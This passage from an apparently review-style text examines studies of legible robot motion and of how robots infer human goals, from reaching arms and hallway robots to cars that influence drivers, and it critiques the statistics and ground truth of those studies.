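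As the model predicts, the predictable paths got ratings 0.8 points higher on average, and the legible paths got higher guessing scores (6.75 against 5.73, p = 0.019). But the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure. The predictability result also did not hold for HERB, whose legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as the predictable one. Dragan and Srinivasa say the result held for the human, but the p-value they print for that comparison, 0.28, is not significant and may be a misprint.

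The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would approach from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The model's cost function evidently did not match what these people expected.

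HERB's legible path still helped people guess the goal, even though the researchers had calculated its legibility from that same cost function. Better guesses are therefore weak evidence for the formula. The experiment tested only which of two paths was clearer, and a watcher who picks the object on the side the hand swerves toward would also do better with the exaggerated path. To test the formula itself, the researchers would have needed to compare its probabilities with how often people guessed right at each point.

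### When exaggeration goes too far

The formula has no built-in limit on exaggeration. In the cup example, it still assigns blue a probability of 0.996 when the hand has swept ten units to the right, far past the blue cup. A real watcher might reasonably conclude that the robot is broken or has a different goal.

In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with seven paths for a simulated dot, each with a different limit on how inefficient it could be. Among 297 people who each saw one path, guessing scores rose with the first few increases in the limit and then levelled off. Scores did not fall significantly for the most exaggerated paths, although the researchers had expected them to. With the widest path, people tended to guess either almost at once or at the end, so the score gave little information about the middle of the movement.

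In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less sure of the correct goal with the widest path than with a moderate one, and they believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The formula cannot represent that belief because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list. The researchers responded by limiting how inefficient the path could be, which keeps the robot within the range where the model works but does not improve the model's description of confused people.

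### Making tea with a robot

People who watch videos only have to guess the robot's goal, but in a 2015 study by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, 18 people also had to act on their guesses while filling tea orders with a real robot. As the robot reached for a coloured cup, the participant had to work out which one it was fetching and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. The functional condition was a weak baseline because the researchers deliberately chose the least legible of several functional paths.

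The main comparison is therefore between legible and predictable motion. When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one in 33% less time with legible motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster with it. When the cups were far apart, the type of motion made no difference, as the model predicts.

Total task time did not differ significantly (p = 0.27). Some participants guessed the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Still, legible motion probably saved most people some time overall. Of the 18 participants, 15 finished sooner with it, and a sign test, which the researchers did not report, gives p = 0.008. The degrees of freedom in their own test match an analysis of 54 unrelated measurements, rather than three from each of 18 people. If they did treat the measurements as unrelated, they lost much of the advantage of a within-participants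 design.

Participants also rated the legible motion as slightly more predictable than the predictable motion, contrary to the model. Dragan and colleagues suggest that people rationalized whichever motion was easier to work with as the one they would have expected. To check, they asked 16 people online to choose the video that better matched their expectations, without having to guess the cup. About 70% of the choices went to the predictable motion (reported p = 0.0251). A one-sided test gives exactly this p-value for 22 out of 32 choices, so the researchers apparently treated two choices per person as independent. Eleven out of 16 people would give p = 0.11, so the follow-up is only weak evidence for their explanation, though the explanation is plausible.

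### Studies in which exaggeration did not help

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, describe two earlier comparisons that did not favor legible motion. In one, straight movements conveyed intent better than curved ones. In the other, simple and straight movements could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot was.

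Their own study began with how people signal a goal. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles placed 5 cm apart, once while the experimenter ignored them and once while he watched and they tried to make their target clear through movement alone. They took longer when trying to communicate (750 milliseconds against 650) and opened their hand fully earlier in the reach. Many also changed how they grasped the bottle. Few visibly exaggerated their path, though the video could not have captured deviations of a centimetre or two. The two people in the pilot whose exaggeration matched the model's recommendations already knew about the research.

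The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm and asked 30 people to guess its target. Slower movement and a change of grasp led to faster and more accurate guesses, while exaggeration made guessing harder. So a path can score well on the formula and still mislead people, and the formula leaves out cues that help them.

A watcher's position matters too. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni showed 300 online participants a robot waiter approaching one of two restaurant tables. Each saw the scene from five seats and continuously moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was heading for. From the seat with the worst view, the standard legible path was in sight only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also planned a path for each seat, giving more weight to movements near the centre of the view from that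 seat.

These paths helped people in seats with a poor view, whose guesses stayed correct for a longer final stretch of the robot's approach. People who could already see most of the room gained little or nothing, and sometimes did worse. When the robot was heading to the participant's own table, the new paths also produced more moments of confusion for people in three of the five seats. In one of those seats, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.81 per video.

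Taylor and colleagues suspect that sharp turns were the cause. Their formula, like the original, depends on the robot's position but not the direction it is facing, because the cost of the path so far cancels out. A robot can be closer to one table while facing the other. When participants explained how they had judged the goal, 158 mentioned the direction of movement, 92 the robot's eyes or gaze, and only 63 its distance from the tables. When asked how they would make their own path clear if they were the waiter, 88 said they would take a direct or straight one.

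When a robot explains its movements aloud, people don't have to infer its goal from them. In *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak et al., 2025), robots described each movement aloud during simulated bathing, shaving and feeding. The 16 participants found this clearer than a scripted announcement or silence.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

Someone who meets a robot in a corridor mostly needs to know which side it will pass on, not where it will end up. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared these two kinds of intent, passing side and destination, in a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth putting stickers on easels while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them. Each person experienced five versions of the robot's control program.

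One version signalled the robot's destination, another signalled nothing, and a third steered towards a side assigned at random. Two adaptive versions responded to the person's movement. One chose the side the person seemed less likely to take, and the other reinforced whichever side was already emerging. In the table, clearance time is how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were on course to pass at a comfortable distance.

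| What the robot signalled | Rated competence (1–9) | Clearance time (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging side, reinforced | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Side the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Random side | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

People also walked more smoothly, with less acceleration, when the robot signalled a side than when it signalled its destination or gave no signal. Signalling the destination failed because people didn't need that information, as the robot always went to the opposite end of the hallway. The formula may describe how people choose between goals and still be useless if the robot's list contains the wrong goals.

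It is less certain whether people inferred the passing side earlier. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell "where the robot wants to go" did not differ significantly between versions. They may have taken the phrase to mean the robot's destination, which was obvious in every version. In an exploratory analysis, Goyal and colleagues interpreted a longer clearance time as a sign of earlier understanding. But clearance time depends on how both the robot and the person move, so a robot that moves aside early increases it even if the person has noticed nothing.

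Social convention also complicates the result. People and robots passed on the same side in 69% of encounters, and Ikeda, Higger and colleagues argue that legibility, social norms and perceived safety overlap when robots move through hallways. The random-side version helps to separate them because it followed the convention only about half the time, yet still produced smoother walking than the versions that signalled no side.

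In a second study, 45 new participants did the same task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only the two adaptive versions and the one that signalled nothing. The comparison group was the 45 people from the first study. A four-page conference report from 2026 describes the same two studies, so the evidence comes from 90 people in total.

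Distracted participants did not rate the three versions significantly differently, but they walked more smoothly when the robot reinforced the emerging side than when it signalled nothing. Clearance times were longer than in the first study for all three versions, rising from 0.28 to 0.81 seconds even for the robot that signalled nothing. Slower walking probably explains part of the increase, and the robot also accelerated more around distracted people, so the longer times don't necessarily mean that distracted people understood the robot sooner than attentive ones.

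The hallway model represents inattention with a number that works as the inverse of β, so a more distracted watcher's beliefs are closer to an even split. Under this model, distraction should weaken the effect of the robot's signals. Goyal and colleagues instead predicted that distracted people would benefit more, and found no evidence that the benefit changed in either direction. With 45 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. The researchers also never asked participants during an encounter which side they expected the robot to take, which would have tested the model's account of inattention directly.

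## Studies in which the person's goal is known or reported

When people guess a robot's goal, researchers know the right answer because they programmed the robot. When a robot guesses a person's goal, they need some other record of what the person wanted, which they call ground truth. There are four main ways to get it, and each has a weakness. For the person choosing between a red and a blue cup, they would work like this:

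- The researcher tells the person to take the red cup. This gives a definite answer, but it tests obedience to instructions as much as intent, and someone following an order may not move like someone who wants a drink.
- The researcher asks which cup the person wants. People can't always put what they want into words, and a question in the middle of a reach may change the reach.
- The researcher waits to see which cup the person picks up. This disturbs nobody, but it misses any goal the person gave up on the way and treats a cup grabbed by mistake as the one they wanted.
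- The robot shows its conclusion and the person says whether it is right. Recognising a goal is easier than describing it, but people may also accept one that is merely close.

### Correcting a robot arm by hand

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) assigned participants the goal. Their robot arm carried a cup and made one mistake in each task, either tilting the cup, holding it too high above the table or passing it over a laptop. Ten people corrected the arm by pushing it. The researchers had no access to each person's own preferences, so they chose the correct movement themselves and showed it to participants beforehand, next to the robot's faulty one.

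The robot learned from each push in three steps:

1. It bent the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push and treated the result as the path the person wanted.
2. It compared the features of the two paths, such as height above the table.
3. It adjusted the weight of each feature in its reward function and planned a new path.

The adjustment follows a simple rule, in which α sets how much the robot learns from one push:

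new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

Bajcsy and colleagues derived this rule from a version of the noisily rational model that penalizes paths that depart from the robot's plan. The penalty is subtracted from the path's reward and represents the effort of pushing.

Participants attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way when pushed but then returned to its original path. With the learning robot, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the assigned one (p < 0.0001 for each). They rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but found the learning robot no easier to predict.

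The tests of force, time and path have 116 degrees of freedom, as they would if the 120 attempts were independent, but only ten people made those attempts. The survey tests used people as the unit and found similarly clear differences, so a stricter analysis would probably not overturn the result.

The study shows that a robot can learn an assigned goal from pushes well enough to act on it. It gives less evidence about whether the noisily rational model describes how people push, because it compared the learning robot only with one that learned nothing. Bajcsy and colleagues also point out that two earlier learning methods with different starting points lead to almost the same rule. The robot also knew in advance which two features mattered, speed and whichever one was wrong, but people with their own preferences might have cared about something else.

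A push can also change things the person meant to leave alone. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), which develops the same method further, gives the example of someone who pushes a cup of coffee towards the table and accidentally tilts it. Under the rule above, the robot would learn that the person wants the cup tilted. To avoid this, the robot assumes that each push is meant to change only one feature. It infers which feature the person most likely meant and leaves the other weights unchanged. This prevents some accidental learning, but if someone deliberately changes two things with one push, the robot learns only one of them.

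### Spoken commands without feedback

In *IntenBot*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned goals to 12 people in a virtual home with 7 rooms and 95 objects. Each participant gave a virtual robot 54 commands, such as asking it to bring the wine from the living room. For some commands, they had to say everything the robot needed to know, while for others they had to leave out at least one detail and supply it by looking or pointing, as in "Bring me that". They never learned whether the robot had understood, so they couldn't adapt to its mistakes.

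The researchers later gave the recordings to a language model, which listed nine instructions the person might have meant. They counted a command as understood if any of the nine matched the assigned task, which gave an accuracy of 73.6%. None of the participants was a native English speaker, so the researchers then corrected speech-recognition errors by hand. They also stopped counting it as an error when the model split a task with several objects into separate suggestions. With both changes, accuracy rose to 95.4%. Neither figure measures how often the first suggestion was right, which is what matters for a robot that has to act without asking.

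The researchers also tuned the system on the recordings they used to score it. They tried many settings for how far an object could be from the direction of a person's gaze or finger and still count as a possible target, and kept the best pair, 14° for gaze and 11° for pointing. In a pilot for their next study, these ranges included so many objects that accuracy fell, so they gave priority to objects within 2.8° of the gaze and 8° of the finger.

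The assigned goals may have influenced how people expressed themselves. Participants saw a reminder of the task before each command, which they wouldn't have in everyday life, and three of them said the reminder made it easy to give a complete spoken instruction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why fully spoken commands were more accurate than those that relied on looking and pointing.

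### Judging the goal by what the person does next

In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), ten participants lined up four pairs of electrical connectors in whatever order they chose, and a robot arm followed to press each pair together. The arm sometimes failed, partly because the researchers had added small random errors to its aim. The participant then had to guide it to the right spot by hand.

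The robot therefore had to infer which connector the person was working on and whether they wanted to guide the arm. It used a model in which the wrist moves towards its target at roughly its recent speed, with some random scatter, rather than the noisily rational model. In this model, the person has a 99% chance of keeping the same goal from one video frame to the next, so at 30 frames a second the goal changes about every three seconds on average.

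The paper gives frame-by-frame accuracy for one illustrated trial. The robot was right about the person's target in 90.0% of frames and about whether they wanted to guide the arm in 87.8%. To calculate these figures, the researchers had to label the correct answer for every frame, even when the hand was travelling between connectors. For simplicity, they labelled all such frames as heading for the area where the loose parts lay, but noted that the person's real intention may have varied. Yet a prediction would be most useful in these frames, because the target is already fairly clear once the hand is at a connector.

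A broader measure is how often the robot wrongly inferred that someone wanted to guide it. The researchers recorded these false alarms by hand and found at least one in 54 of the 116 trials with the two full versions of the system. But what counts as a false alarm depends on the source of the ground truth. In one example, a participant thought the robot had failed, reached out to guide it, saw that nothing was wrong and pulled back. The robot's inference was wrong if judged by the participant's final action, but right if judged by what they wanted when they reached out.

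Participants also rated how well the robot recognised whether they wanted to guide it. One version kept checking for this as it approached the person's hand, and backed off if the hand moved away. It scored 4.7 out of 5, against 3.7 for a version without this check (p < 0.05). Both versions used the same method to detect the wish initially, and the version with the check had more false alarms per trial (0.86 against 0.58). Its higher rating therefore probably reflects how well it recovered from wrong guesses. Participants could see only the robot's behaviour, so when it quickly abandoned a wrong guess, they may have thought it had understood them.

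### Asking people to state their rules

Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, combined several sources of ground truth. They showed 35 people eight pictures of coloured objects in and around a box, all of which followed the same 12 rules about which objects should touch or lie to one side of others. Without seeing the rules, participants made eight arrangements of their own that followed whatever patterns they had noticed, then described the patterns in plain language. Finally, they learned a formal language for such rules and wrote the patterns in it.

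The software inferred rules from each person's arrangements without assuming noisy choices. It first found every rule of a permitted form that all eight arrangements satisfied. It then used randomly placed objects to estimate the probability that the arrangements would satisfy each rule by chance, and kept the rules for which this probability was below 5%. Suppose the eight arrangements contain 24 red objects. If a randomly placed object satisfies a rule 90% of the time, all 24 will satisfy it with probability 0.9^24, or about 8%, so the software drops the rule. If a randomly placed object satisfies the rule 50% of the time, the probability is less than one in ten million, so the software keeps it.

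The table shows the average percentage of participants for whom each method recovered the original rules.

| Rules | Inferred from arrangements | Plain language | Formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| 4–6 | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| 7–9 | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| 10–12 | 80% | 3% | 2% |

People's statements evidently don't cover all the patterns in their behaviour. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that people leave out part of what they intend. That is plausible for rules 4 to 9, which most participants described in plain language but few could write formally. Rules 10 to 12 are harder to interpret, because hardly anyone mentioned them in any form. Participants may have followed them without being able to say so, or they may have copied the general look of the pictures and satisfied these rules as a side effect. The test against random placement can't distinguish between these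 explanations, because a side effect of a deliberate pattern is also unlikely to arise by chance.

The researchers then showed each participant two new computer-generated arrangements, one based on the inferred rules and one on the rules the participant had written formally. People tended to agree that the first matched their own arrangements and to disagree that the second did (p < 0.000001 for each). The comparison favored the inferred rules because participants had only just learned the formal language. An arrangement based on their plain-language descriptions would have made a stronger test. Participants judged whether the picture matched "patterns in my demonstrations", so they could agree because the software had reproduced what they did, whether or not it had found what they wanted.

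### Why a consistent inference can still be wrong

In the LESS study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug and were told what to keep it near or away from. Bobu and colleagues measured only how much the robot's conclusions depended on an arbitrary step in the calculation, not whether they matched those instructions.

To work out how probable a demonstrated path is, the robot has to compare it with every other path the person could have chosen. An arm can follow infinitely many paths, so the software uses a random sample, and a different sample can lead to a different conclusion from the same demonstration. The researchers drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 paths, and measured how much the ten conclusions at each size differed.

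In the laptop task, LESS, which makes similar paths share their weight, gave more consistent conclusions than the noisily rational model when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or more, the two models did not differ significantly. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task, but in the task about the person's body the models differed significantly only at 1,000 paths.

Consistency is useful because if two samples lead to different conclusions from the same demonstration, at least one conclusion must be inaccurate. But a program that ignored the demonstration and always concluded that the person wanted to avoid the laptop would be perfectly consistent, and it would be wrong about people who were trying to keep the mug near the table.

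The same study shows how consistency can mislead. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the noisily rational model instead became the more consistent of the two at small sample sizes. They attribute this to the model's tendency to learn too much from demonstrations with few near-copies. One person's demonstration may or may not have few near-copies, depending on the sample, but a group of 12 is likely to include some that do. Those few then dominate what the model infers every time, even if they are not typical of the group. Bobu and colleagues say it remains unclear which model was more accurate.

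The instructions provided part of a ground truth, which the researchers could have used to check whether the robot gave the most weight to the feature they had named. The instructions did not determine a full reward function, because they did not specify how much participants should care about the laptop compared with moving efficiently.

### Noticing that no known goal fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of check with a very similar arm task. The main question was whether a robot can tell that a person wants something that isn't on its list.

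Their method estimates β along with the goal. Suppose the robot knows only about a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right, and moving toward the goal cup has a reward one point higher than moving the other way. If the person makes nine movements to the left and one to the right, the red cup fits best, with a probability of 0.9 for "left" and a β of about 2.2. If the person instead wants something straight ahead and makes five movements each way, the best-fitting probability is 0.5 for either cup, and the best β is zero. The low β indicates that the movements don't look purposeful under either goal.

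The warning works only if the robot holds the overall size of the reward function fixed, because larger rewards can offset a lower β.

With pushes, the robot has to estimate β while the arm is moving, so the researchers used a shortcut. The robot compares the actual push with the weakest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of weakest equivalent push²))

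Here, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10. If the robot's model includes only height, 3 units straight down would have done the same job with a squared size of 9, so the difference is 1. For a push of 3 down and 4 sideways, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, so the estimated β is one-sixteenth as large. Most of that push had no effect on height, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

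The researchers first tested the method on complete demonstrations from 12 people, and the results depended on the task:

- When people avoided a laptop and the robot had that feature on its list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right conclusion with a high β.
- When people kept the cup away from their body, which was not on the list, β was low for every goal the robot considered.
- When they did the same from a different starting position, some of their paths happened to stay clear of the laptop too. From such a path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.
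- When people kept the cup near the table, which was on the list, single demonstrations could still look unreliable. The robot's formula favoured dropping the cup to the table at once, whereas most people lowered it gradually. The robot identified the goal more clearly from all 12 demonstrations together.

The warning can therefore fail to appear when a goal missing from the robot's set resembles one in it. It can also appear when the goal is in the set but is described differently from the way people think of it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. A low β alone also can't distinguish either problem from a clumsy person.

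To calibrate the method for pushes, the researchers asked another 12 people to each correct the robot with single pushes. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). The robot could then convert each estimate into a probability that its model could explain the push, and learn less when that probability was low.

In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that held a cup too high or at the wrong angle. As in the 2017 study, the researchers showed participants the movement to teach. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the relevant feature. One version of the robot learned fully from every push, and the other used the estimate of β.

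When the robot lacked the feature, its final movement was closer to the assigned one with the estimate than without it (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less along the way (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. This is encouraging, but the researchers ran no equivalence test, so the estimate could still lead to slightly worse results in that case. The main analysis also has 187 degrees of freedom, which is close to the 192 recorded rounds and far more than 12 people could provide.

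Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the estimate. The paper reports p = 0.0046, but the degrees of freedom printed beside it imply about 0.02.

This method keeps the robot from learning something false, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could also stop and ask for clarification.

### When several goals fit equally well

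A low β can indicate that none of the robot's goals fits the person's behaviour, but it doesn't help when more than one goal fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't uniquely determine both what a person wants and how the person chooses actions based on those wants. A change in the assumed way of choosing can offset any change in the assumed reward.

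Three hypothetical people illustrate the problem. The first wants the red cup and chooses in the usual noisily rational way. The second wants the blue cup but systematically favours the worse option (a negative β). The third doesn't care which cup they get and takes the red one 73% of the time out of habit.

| Person | Reward of red and blue | How they choose | Chance of taking red | What the robot should fetch |
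|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2 and 1 | β = 1 | 0.73 | Red |
| Anti-rational | −2 and −1 | β = −1 | 0.73 | Blue |
| Habit-driven | 0 and 0 | Habit | 0.73 | Either |

For the first person, the model takes the exponentials of 2 and 1. For the second, multiplying −2 and −1 by a β of −1 also gives 2 and 1, so the model predicts the same behavior for both people. No number of observed reaches can distinguish them, yet a robot that mistakes the second person for the first will keep fetching the wrong cup.

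Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because it can't separate the true explanation from others that would lead a robot to serve the person very badly. In the example, the anti-rational explanation is hardly more complicated than the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs. The habit-driven explanation is arguably simpler than both, because it needs no reward.

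Researchers can narrow the possibilities in practice by varying the situation. If the person habitually reaches left, swapping the cups will reveal this, because the person will now tend to take the blue one. But swapping them will not reveal a habit of taking whatever is red, and it will never distinguish the rational person from the anti-rational one, because their choices match in every arrangement.

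Asking people what they want can also help. Someone who says "I'd like the red cup" and then takes it is probably not anti-rational, meaning someone who systematically acts against their own wishes. But answering is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person might misreport their wishes too. Researchers who use the answers as evidence therefore have to assume that people usually say what they want.

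Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such assumptions are unavoidable and that observation alone can't supply them. The noisily rational model already assumes that β is never negative. Studies with assigned goals also assume that participants adopt the goal the researcher gives them. Both assumptions are reasonable for someone fetching a cup, and few people would take the anti-rational explanation seriously. The argument still matters because it shows that researchers choose to exclude such explanations before the study, which doesn't itself rule them out.

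A more ordinary version of the problem would remain even if a model perfectly predicted how often a person makes each choice. Suppose someone takes the red cup 73% of the time and the blue one 27% of the time. Under the noisily rational model, the person always prefers red and the blue choices are errors, so a helpful robot should fetch red every time. If the person's taste instead changes from day to day, they wanted the blue cup whenever they chose it, and the same robot will be wrong 27% of the time. A robot that has to fetch the cup therefore needs to know which explanation is true, while one that only has to keep out of the way of the person's hand can use the percentages alone.

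## Working with the robot: task results and what participants say

To show that a model of intent is useful, researchers most often build two robots that differ only in how they model the person. Each participant works with both, and the researchers compare how long the task takes, how often the person and robot get in each other's way, and how participants rate each robot.

This design is popular partly because it doesn't require ground truth about what each person wanted. If people finish a task sooner with one robot than with another, the first is better for the task. But without that ground truth, the result is hard to interpret, because a robot can be faster for reasons unrelated to understanding people.

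### Stacking cups beside a robot arm

Kwon and colleagues followed their online survey about cup towers with an experiment on a real robot arm. Ten people from Stanford University took part, and six had used the robot before. Participants again chose between a stable tower and an unstable one with a slightly higher expected score. This time the person and the robot picked up cups from the same table, so a wrong guess about the tower could make both reach for the same cup.

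One robot used the noisily rational model of expected points, so it predicted that people would build the unstable tower. The other used the risk-aware model, based on prospect theory, and predicted the stable tower. Participants practised ten times, five with each robot in mixed order, and learned from experience how often the towers fell. They then built one tower with each robot, and the researchers recorded the results.

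Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so the noisily rational robot often reached for a cup the person wanted and had to plan a new movement. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner (t(9) = 2.89, p = 0.02) and the robot's hand travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24). The researchers used this distance to measure safety, since a robot that gets in someone's way has to take a longer route. They report p < 0.05 for the distance, but a two-sided test gives 0.052. Their questionnaire results fit two-sided tests, so by the same standard the difference in distance is not quite significant at the 0.05 level.

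In this task, the two models differed only in their guess about which tower people would build. The risk-aware robot guessed the stable tower and was right about three-quarters of the time, while the noisily rational robot guessed the unstable one and was right about a quarter of the time. A robot with no model of risk would have made the same guess as the risk-aware one if it had followed the rule "expect the stable tower" or counted which towers people built during practice. The experiment is decent evidence that a better guess saves time, but it doesn't favour prospect theory over other explanations of why people prefer the stable tower.

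Completion time also depends on what people built. The stable tower took more effort, and participants could choose a different tower in each of their two recorded trials. If someone did, their two times came from different tasks as well as different robots. With only ten people, a few such cases could noticeably change the average.

### Cars that try to make drivers react

A robot can also use a model of a person to influence them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a self-driving car that plans in two steps:

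1. For each plan the car could follow, it predicts the driver's response, which is whatever scores highest on the driver's reward function given that plan.
2. It picks the plan whose predicted response scores highest on the car's own reward function.

The researchers estimated the driver's reward function from demonstrations in a driving simulator. The model makes the strong assumptions that the driver knows what the car is about to do and responds to it without error.

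In the user study in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In the baseline condition, the autonomous car's reward function favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, it also rewarded a particular effect on the driver. To slow the driver down, for instance, the researchers subtracted the square of the driver's speed from the autonomous car's reward.

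| Intended effect | What the car did | What drivers did, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Merged in front of the driver | Drove more slowly (F(1, 160) = 228.5) |
| Move left or right | Blocked two lanes, leaving the third free | Moved further to the intended side (F(2, 227) = 55.6) |
| Cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often (χ² = 106.4) |

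All three results have p < 0.0001. The tests for speed and lane position evidently treat each drive as a separate data point, since ten drivers are too few to give 160 or 227 degrees of freedom. The differences are so large that they would probably remain significant under a stricter analysis.

It is less clear what the results show about the model of the driver. The cars being compared had different aims but used the same model, so the study can't show that this model is better than another. Drivers did move in the direction the model predicted, but any model in which people avoid crashes also predicts that a driver will brake when a car cuts in and will use the third lane when the other two are blocked.

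Sadigh's graphs contain a more demanding test. They include a simulated driver who follows the model exactly, and Sadigh acknowledges that real drivers did not fully match it. The gap between the predicted and actual paths measures how well the model describes behaviour, and researchers could compare it with the gap for a simpler model. Motorway recordings allow the same comparison with far more drivers.

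A later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also compared its planner with one that treats the person as a moving obstacle. Planning with the driver model was more efficient. This comparison is closer to the usual two-robot design, but it shows only that modeling some reaction from the person is better than modeling none.

### How much does perfect knowledge help?

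Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a more informative design. They varied how early and how accurately a robot learned the person's goal, but kept its action-planning method the same.

Participants played an online game in which a human figure and a robot had to visit a set of circles as quickly as possible. Either one could complete some circles alone, while others required both to be there at once. The researchers recruited 234 people and kept 196 after exclusions. Each person played with three robots:

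- The fixed robot planned once at the start and changed its plan only when it could no longer carry it out.
- The reactive robot learned the person's goal when they reached it, then replanned.
- The predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way.

For half of the participants, the predictive robot inferred the goal from the figure's movement, using the noisily rational model and Bayes' rule. For the other half, the software gave the robot the correct goal as soon as the person clicked on a circle. The table shows times and ratings as differences from those for the reactive robot. The last column shows how often the person and the robot competed for the same circle.

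| Robot | Completion time | Rating (7-point scale) | Competed for a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 s slower | 0.72 lower | 18.1% |
| Reactive | – | – | 14.6% |
| Predictive, inferred goal | 0.47 s faster | 0.91 higher | 8.6% |
| Predictive, given goal | 0.69 s faster | 1.44 higher | 1.5% |

The robot that had to infer the goal got it wrong 27% of the time on average, and up to 41% in the hardest layout. It still saved about two-thirds as much time as the robot with perfect knowledge (0.47 versus 0.69 seconds). A mistake early in a movement adds little time if the robot corrects it before going far.

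The robots also assumed that people, after reaching their current goal, would follow the best possible plan for the rest of the game. Liu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and suggest that frequent replanning limited its effect. A robot can therefore perform well even when its model of people is wrong, as simulations with deliberately wrong models also suggest.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the robot that inferred the goal completed 1.7 more of the 39 single-person circles than the robot with perfect knowledge. They speculate that when this robot misjudged where the person was going, it went to a different circle and completed it. If so, errors partly caused the higher count, which the researchers had intended as a sign of a more helpful robot.

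The study has a serious limitation as a test of intent models. Participants only clicked on a circle, and the software moved their figure along a preset curve. The researchers added the curve because the robot would have recognised the goal almost immediately from a straight path. The error rate of 27% therefore measures how well the noisily rational model handles curves the researchers drew, and might be higher or lower with real human movement. The researchers also chose layouts where they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, so the time savings may not apply to other layouts. The study still provides good evidence that knowing a goal earlier and more accurately helps, because the robot used that knowledge in the same way wherever it came from.

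### When the robot influences the goal

The robots described so far infer a goal that the person already has. Some recent robots instead act to make the goal easier to infer, or to persuade the person to choose a different one.

The cooking robot designed by Ghose and colleagues favours steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and leaves the steps that reveal the dish to the person. Across 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, it caused 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7 to 11 for three other methods.

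However, the cooks in these tests were simulated, and they followed the same kind of recipe descriptions the researchers had used to train the robot. In the two demonstrations with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the cook. The results are promising, but they don't show whether the robot can prompt someone who doesn't know how it works.

The researchers' scoring method would be useful in any user study. They logged the robot's best guesses at every step and reported when it first guessed correctly, when it last guessed wrongly and what percentage of its guesses were correct. They also tested versions of the robot that used only part of its scoring rule. The version that used only the part for keeping its actions useful for many recipes predicted the dish well but wasted more steps. The version that used only the part meant to make the person's goal clearer wasted fewer steps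 but predicted poorly, so without the log of guesses it would have seemed to understand the cook better.

Sadigh gives the example of a car that edges into the next lane to see whether the driver there is paying attention. In simulation and in a user study, this kind of probing identified the driver's state significantly more accurately than passive observation did.

But probing can bother people. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018), ten people drove as an "aggressive" and a "conservative" driver, eight times each, while a researcher controlled the other car. Participants said they felt unsafe when that car changed lanes very close to them. The team used the recorded drives to build a car that probes more carefully, but compared it with alternatives only in simulation.

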